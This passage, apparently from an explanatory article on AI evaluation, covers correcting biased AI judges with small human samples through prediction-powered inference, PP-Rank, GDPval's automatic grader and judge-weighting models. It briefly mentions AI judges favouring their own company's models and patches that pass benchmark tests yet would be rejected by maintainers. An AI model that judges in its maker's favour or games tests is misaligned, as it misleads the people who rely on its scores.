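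Chance error matters less, but it is still too large to separate models with similar rates. The 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 per model. At a true rate of 2%, the 95% interval would extend about half a percentage point either way, so models measured at 2.0% and 2.4% could easily be equally honest.

### Disputes about the criteria

Even if every label is correct, people can disagree about what the score should include and how much each part should count. The answer about chest pain scored 45% on the invented rubric. A second answer that just told the user, in plain words, to call emergency services, without putting that advice first, would score 10 out of 20, or 50%, and win. If the physicians had set the penalty for unexplained terms at 3 points instead of 5, the first answer would score 55% and win, even though the answers and the judge's verdicts were the same.

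Arena makes a similar choice when it averages its five measures, so an invented tool counts as much as the user's final verdict. A company that runs agents unattended might care most about unauthorised actions, while someone who checks every result might care more about how quickly the agent accepts corrections. Publishing the separate results lets each apply their own weights.

The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that the careful review process behind Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark makes subjective judgment more consistent and easier to trace, but not objective, because a group of maintainers and Cognition's researchers still decides what good code is. This improves on a vote only to the extent that others can examine the decision. A doctor can read HealthBench's public criteria and object to them, but FrontierCode's tasks are private, so a maintainer who would disagree with a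 blocker will usually never see it.

Written criteria also cannot cover every good or bad answer. A physician reading a reply about chest pain might notice a dangerous suggestion that nobody thought to put in the rubric. In tests such as OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare finished pieces of work and can notice what a rubric would miss, but every comparison takes an expert's time.

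## Can a few human judgments correct many automatic ones?

Experts do not have time to judge every answer, and AI judges are fast and cheap but biased. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. An AI judge scores a large set of answers, and people score a small random sample of them. The average difference between the human and AI scores on that sample corrects the AI judge's overall result. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applied the method to testing AI models.

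Leaderboards could use the extra precision. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that the top model on Arena's mathematics list in October 2026 could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29.

### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer model A to a rival. An AI judge compares the two models' answers to 10,000 prompts and picks A 60% of the time. The developer then draws 500 other prompts at random from the same source, and both the judge and people compare the answers. On these 500, the judge again picks A 60% of the time, but people pick it only 55% of the time. The estimate is

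corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the large set + average of (human - judge) on the labelled set

= 60% + (55% - 60%) = 55%

This matches the human figure because the judge gave A the same win rate on both sets. If the judge had given A 62% on the large set, the corrected estimate would be 57%. The 500 prompts would then seem slightly less favorable to A than usual, and using the large set would compensate for that.

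The variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is the sum of two parts:

variance = (variance of the judge's verdicts) / N + (variance of the human - judge differences) / n

where N is the size of the large set and n the number of human labels. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.000024.

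The other part depends on how often the judge and people agree. The difference is 0 when they agree and 1 or -1 when they don't. If they agree on 80% of comparisons, the variance of the difference is 0.20 - 0.05², or 0.1975, and dividing by 500 gives 0.000395. The two parts add up to 0.000419, which gives a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points.

An estimate from the 500 human labels alone would have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 / 500, or 0.000495. Reducing that to 0.000419 would take about 590 human labels, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add only as much precision as 90 more human labels would. With 95% agreement, the total variance falls to 0.000119, which is as precise as about 2,080 human labels.

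More verdicts from the same judge would hardly help, because the judge's part of the variance is already tiny. With 80% agreement, even an unlimited number would only raise the 590 to about 630. Disagreement between the judge and the humans on the 500 labelled comparisons limits the precision.

### When the judge makes things worse

In this example, if agreement falls below about 76%, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found lower agreement in practice, with GPT-5.2 matching 68.34% of the human votes in a set from LMArena. At that rate, combining the 500 labels with the 10,000 verdicts would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 380 labels alone.

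A weighted version of the method avoids this loss by discounting a poor judge:

corrected win rate = w × judge's win rate on the large set + average of (human - w × judge) on the labelled set

If w is 1, this is the ordinary correction, and if w is 0, it ignores the judge. Any w between 0 and 1 gives the right answer on average, so the developer can choose the one with the smallest variance. In the example, the best w is about 0.87 for 95% agreement, 0.58 for 80% and 0.34 for 68%.

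The table shows how informative 500 human labels are with each version. The last column gives the number of human labels the weighted version needs for a 95% interval of ±2 percentage points, given unlimited judge verdicts.

| Agreement between judge and people | Worth of 500 labels, ordinary version | Worth of 500 labels, weighted version | Labels needed for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% (chance) | 250 | 500 | 2,380 |
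| 68% | 380 | 570 | 2,080 |
| 80% | 590 | 750 | 1,540 |
| 90% | 1,130 | 1,280 | 860 |
| 95% | 2,080 | 2,230 | 440 |

A developer with a judge like GPT-5.2 would therefore save only about one label in eight. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* tries to make such a judge more useful by training a classifier to predict, from the prompt and the two answers, whether the judge's choice will match the human vote. An evaluator could then filter out the verdicts likely to be wrong.

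A general limit also applies to tests of the strongest models, where the judge may be no better than the models it judges. According to the subtitle of *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a paper cited in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), an AI judge "won't beat twice the data". On that view, 500 human labels could be worth at most 1,000.

### Tests on model rankings

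The calculation above assumes that people label a random sample, but a site like Arena shows strong and new models more often than others. Sargent and colleagues' system, PP-Rank, adapts the method to this uneven sampling. It divides each vote's weight by the probability that the site would choose that pair of models, so a vote on a pair with a 2% chance counts five times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance. It then adds the judge's verdicts, weighted according to how well they predict people's votes.

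They tested PP-Rank on ten models that had answered the same set of about 64,000 prompts. The judge was the average of ten AI judges' scores. Each of 1,000 trials used 10,000 comparisons with votes and 30,000 prompts with only the judge's verdicts:

| Result | Votes alone | Votes and AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the models' scores | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Average width of a confidence interval | 0.341 | 0.276 |
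| Trials with every model in the right place | 28.6% | 35.7% |

The error fell by 36%, about as much as if the site had collected 15,500 votes instead of 10,000. In a separate set of 200 trials, votes alone correctly established which model was best 52% of the time, and adding the judge raised this to 74%.

However, the votes in these trials came from a reward model, an AI model that scores answers, because the dataset had no human votes. Each vote went to the answer with the higher score unless the scores were nearly equal. Human voters are less consistent and therefore harder to predict, so the gain on a real leaderboard could be much smaller.

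The trials also show that intervals can be unreliable if a site ignores how it chose the pairs. Sargent and colleagues calculated 90% intervals for the gaps between models, which should contain the true gap in about 90% of trials. With a rule for choosing pairs similar to one Arena described in 2025, intervals from the standard version of prediction-powered inference contained the true gap for the worst-covered pair in only 17% of trials, compared with 88% for PP-Rank. Intervals based on the judge alone never contained the true gap for the worst-covered pair, because they were narrow and centered on the wrong values.

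For costs, the researchers simulated four models with prices from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens. PP-Rank could compare the expensive models less often without losing precision, but the saving depended on how closely the judge's predictions followed people's true preferences:

| Correlation between judge and true preferences | Cost saving |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
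| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

All of this saving came from running expensive models less often. The number of votes stayed the same, so a site whose models had similar prices would save less. Sargent and colleagues also prove that, when people's votes are partly unpredictable, a site can't estimate a pair's win rate with the usual precision if the chance of showing that pair falls to zero, however good the judge is.

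### Experts and their imitator

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) pairs people with an AI judge differently. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work in 44 occupations, including nursing, law and accounting. A task takes an expert seven hours on average and might require a model to read several files and produce a slide deck or a spreadsheet.

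Other experts in the same occupation then compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes named itself. On the 220 public tasks, experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 study, at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time.

Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For each model, the study used nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total, which is about a year of full-time work for one person. OpenAI therefore also built a grader based on GPT-5 that imitates the experts.

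The researchers scored each verdict as 1 if it favoured the model, 0 if it favoured the professional and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two verdicts' scores. The grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure, so the gap is more significant than it looks.

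Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. It was lower for OpenAI's strong models, which may reflect self-preference, since the grader is also an OpenAI model. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that require internet access. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues add that the grader sees a rubric, but they still recommend experts and do not treat the grader as a full substitute.

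When only the automatic grader is used, its errors directly affect the model's score. Prediction-powered inference could correct for them if experts graded a random sample, but it would only modestly reduce the number of expert comparisons needed. At 66% agreement, the weighted version would make an estimate from 500 expert comparisons about as precise as one from 550 expert comparisons alone. This figure is rough because GDPval counts ties differently from the example.

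A better grader would help only up to a point, because experts disagree. Leaving ties aside, if 82% of experts prefer the same piece of work in every pair, two experts agree about 71% of the time. Even a grader that always chose the majority's favourite would match a single expert only 82% of the time. In the earlier example, such a grader would make 500 labels as useful as about 800.

In GDPval-AA, its version of the test, Artificial Analysis has replaced the experts with AI judges, which compare models' work on the 220 public tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge until a panel of three took over in June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 share the comparisons. Version 2 set the work of human experts at about 1,000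 points, while version 2.1 fixes its scale to a DeepSeek model. GDPval-AA once had the largest weight in the company's overall index but is no longer part of it.

### Weighting judges without human labels

A panel usually gives each judge's verdicts equal weight, although some judges are much better than others at telling answers apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

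P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(-g × (a - b)))

where a and b are the models' strengths and g is judge k's sensitivity to the difference between them. For a gap of 0.575, a judge with g = 1 prefers the stronger model 64% of the time, as in the ordinary formula. A judge with g = 2 prefers it 76% of the time, and one with g = 0.1 only 51%, so its verdicts are almost random.

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the models' strengths and the judges' sensitivities together, without human labels. A judge whose verdicts closely fit the overall ranking gets a high sensitivity and more influence on the estimated strengths. In one group of eight judges, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a sensitivity of 3.5, while a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had 0.05.

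Xu and colleagues tested the method with ten AI judges on 20 models and compared its ranking with the human ranking from early Arena votes. The rank correlation was 0.9955, compared with 0.9699 when every judge had equal weight. Swapping three pairs of neighbours in a list of 20 would give the same correlation of 0.9955. The models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, so most were easy to tell apart.

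The new weights also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues present as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21, so the difference is too small to show which model was better.

Without human labels, the method must assume that the judges' errors are independent, given the models' strengths and the judges' sensitivities. If most judges favor long answers, models that write them will rise in the ranking, and the judges that reward length most consistently will seem the most reliable. A judge that ignores length and checks the facts could get a low weight because it disagrees with the others. Xu and colleagues say that a judge's sensitivity does not measure correctness, and they leave shared biases to future work.

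The data alone can't even show which end of the ranking is the top, because reversing the sign of every model's score and every judge's sensitivity leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The method therefore assumes that judges tend to prefer better answers. This is usually safe, but a small set of human labels would test it and could also reveal a bias the judges share.

Artificial Analysis uses a related formula in AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. The formula uses past verdicts to estimate how often the judges make errors, and allows for those errors. Adding it changed the models' scores but largely preserved their order.

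### What the human sample has to be

Human labels correct an AI judge properly only if they come from a random sample of the comparisons the judge scored. Suppose people in the first example label only comparisons with an obvious winner, and the judge overrates model A by just 1 point on those. The corrected win rate would be 59% instead of 55%, and the interval around it would not account for the error. Voluntary votes carry this risk because users may skip the comparisons they find hardest.

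The sample also has to be current. If a new version of model A writes longer answers, the judge may overrate it by 8 points instead of 5, and last month's labels would correct too little. An update to the judge or a change in users' prompts can have the same effect. PP-Rank assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same, and Sargent and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

A correction for one model may not suit another, since a judge may favour its own company's models. A developer that compares ten models with the same rival and wants 500 human labels for each needs 5,000 labels.

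A judge's error can also vary by topic. A judge that overrates a model by 5 points on average might overrate it by 10 on programming and not at all on history. If the developer splits the 500 labels evenly among ten topics, the interval for each topic extends about 13 points either way at 80% agreement, which is too wide to show the difference.

The correction does not remove errors that the human labellers share. If careful fact-checkers would prefer model A 50% of the time, but ordinary labellers miss its confident mistakes and prefer it 55% of the time, the corrected estimate is still 55%.

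The remedy is better labels, even if there are fewer of them. The formula works with any score that is easy to collect and any more trustworthy one, so it could also correct an automatic benchmark. A programming benchmark could run its software tests on every patch and have maintainers review a random sample. The correction could be large, since METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.
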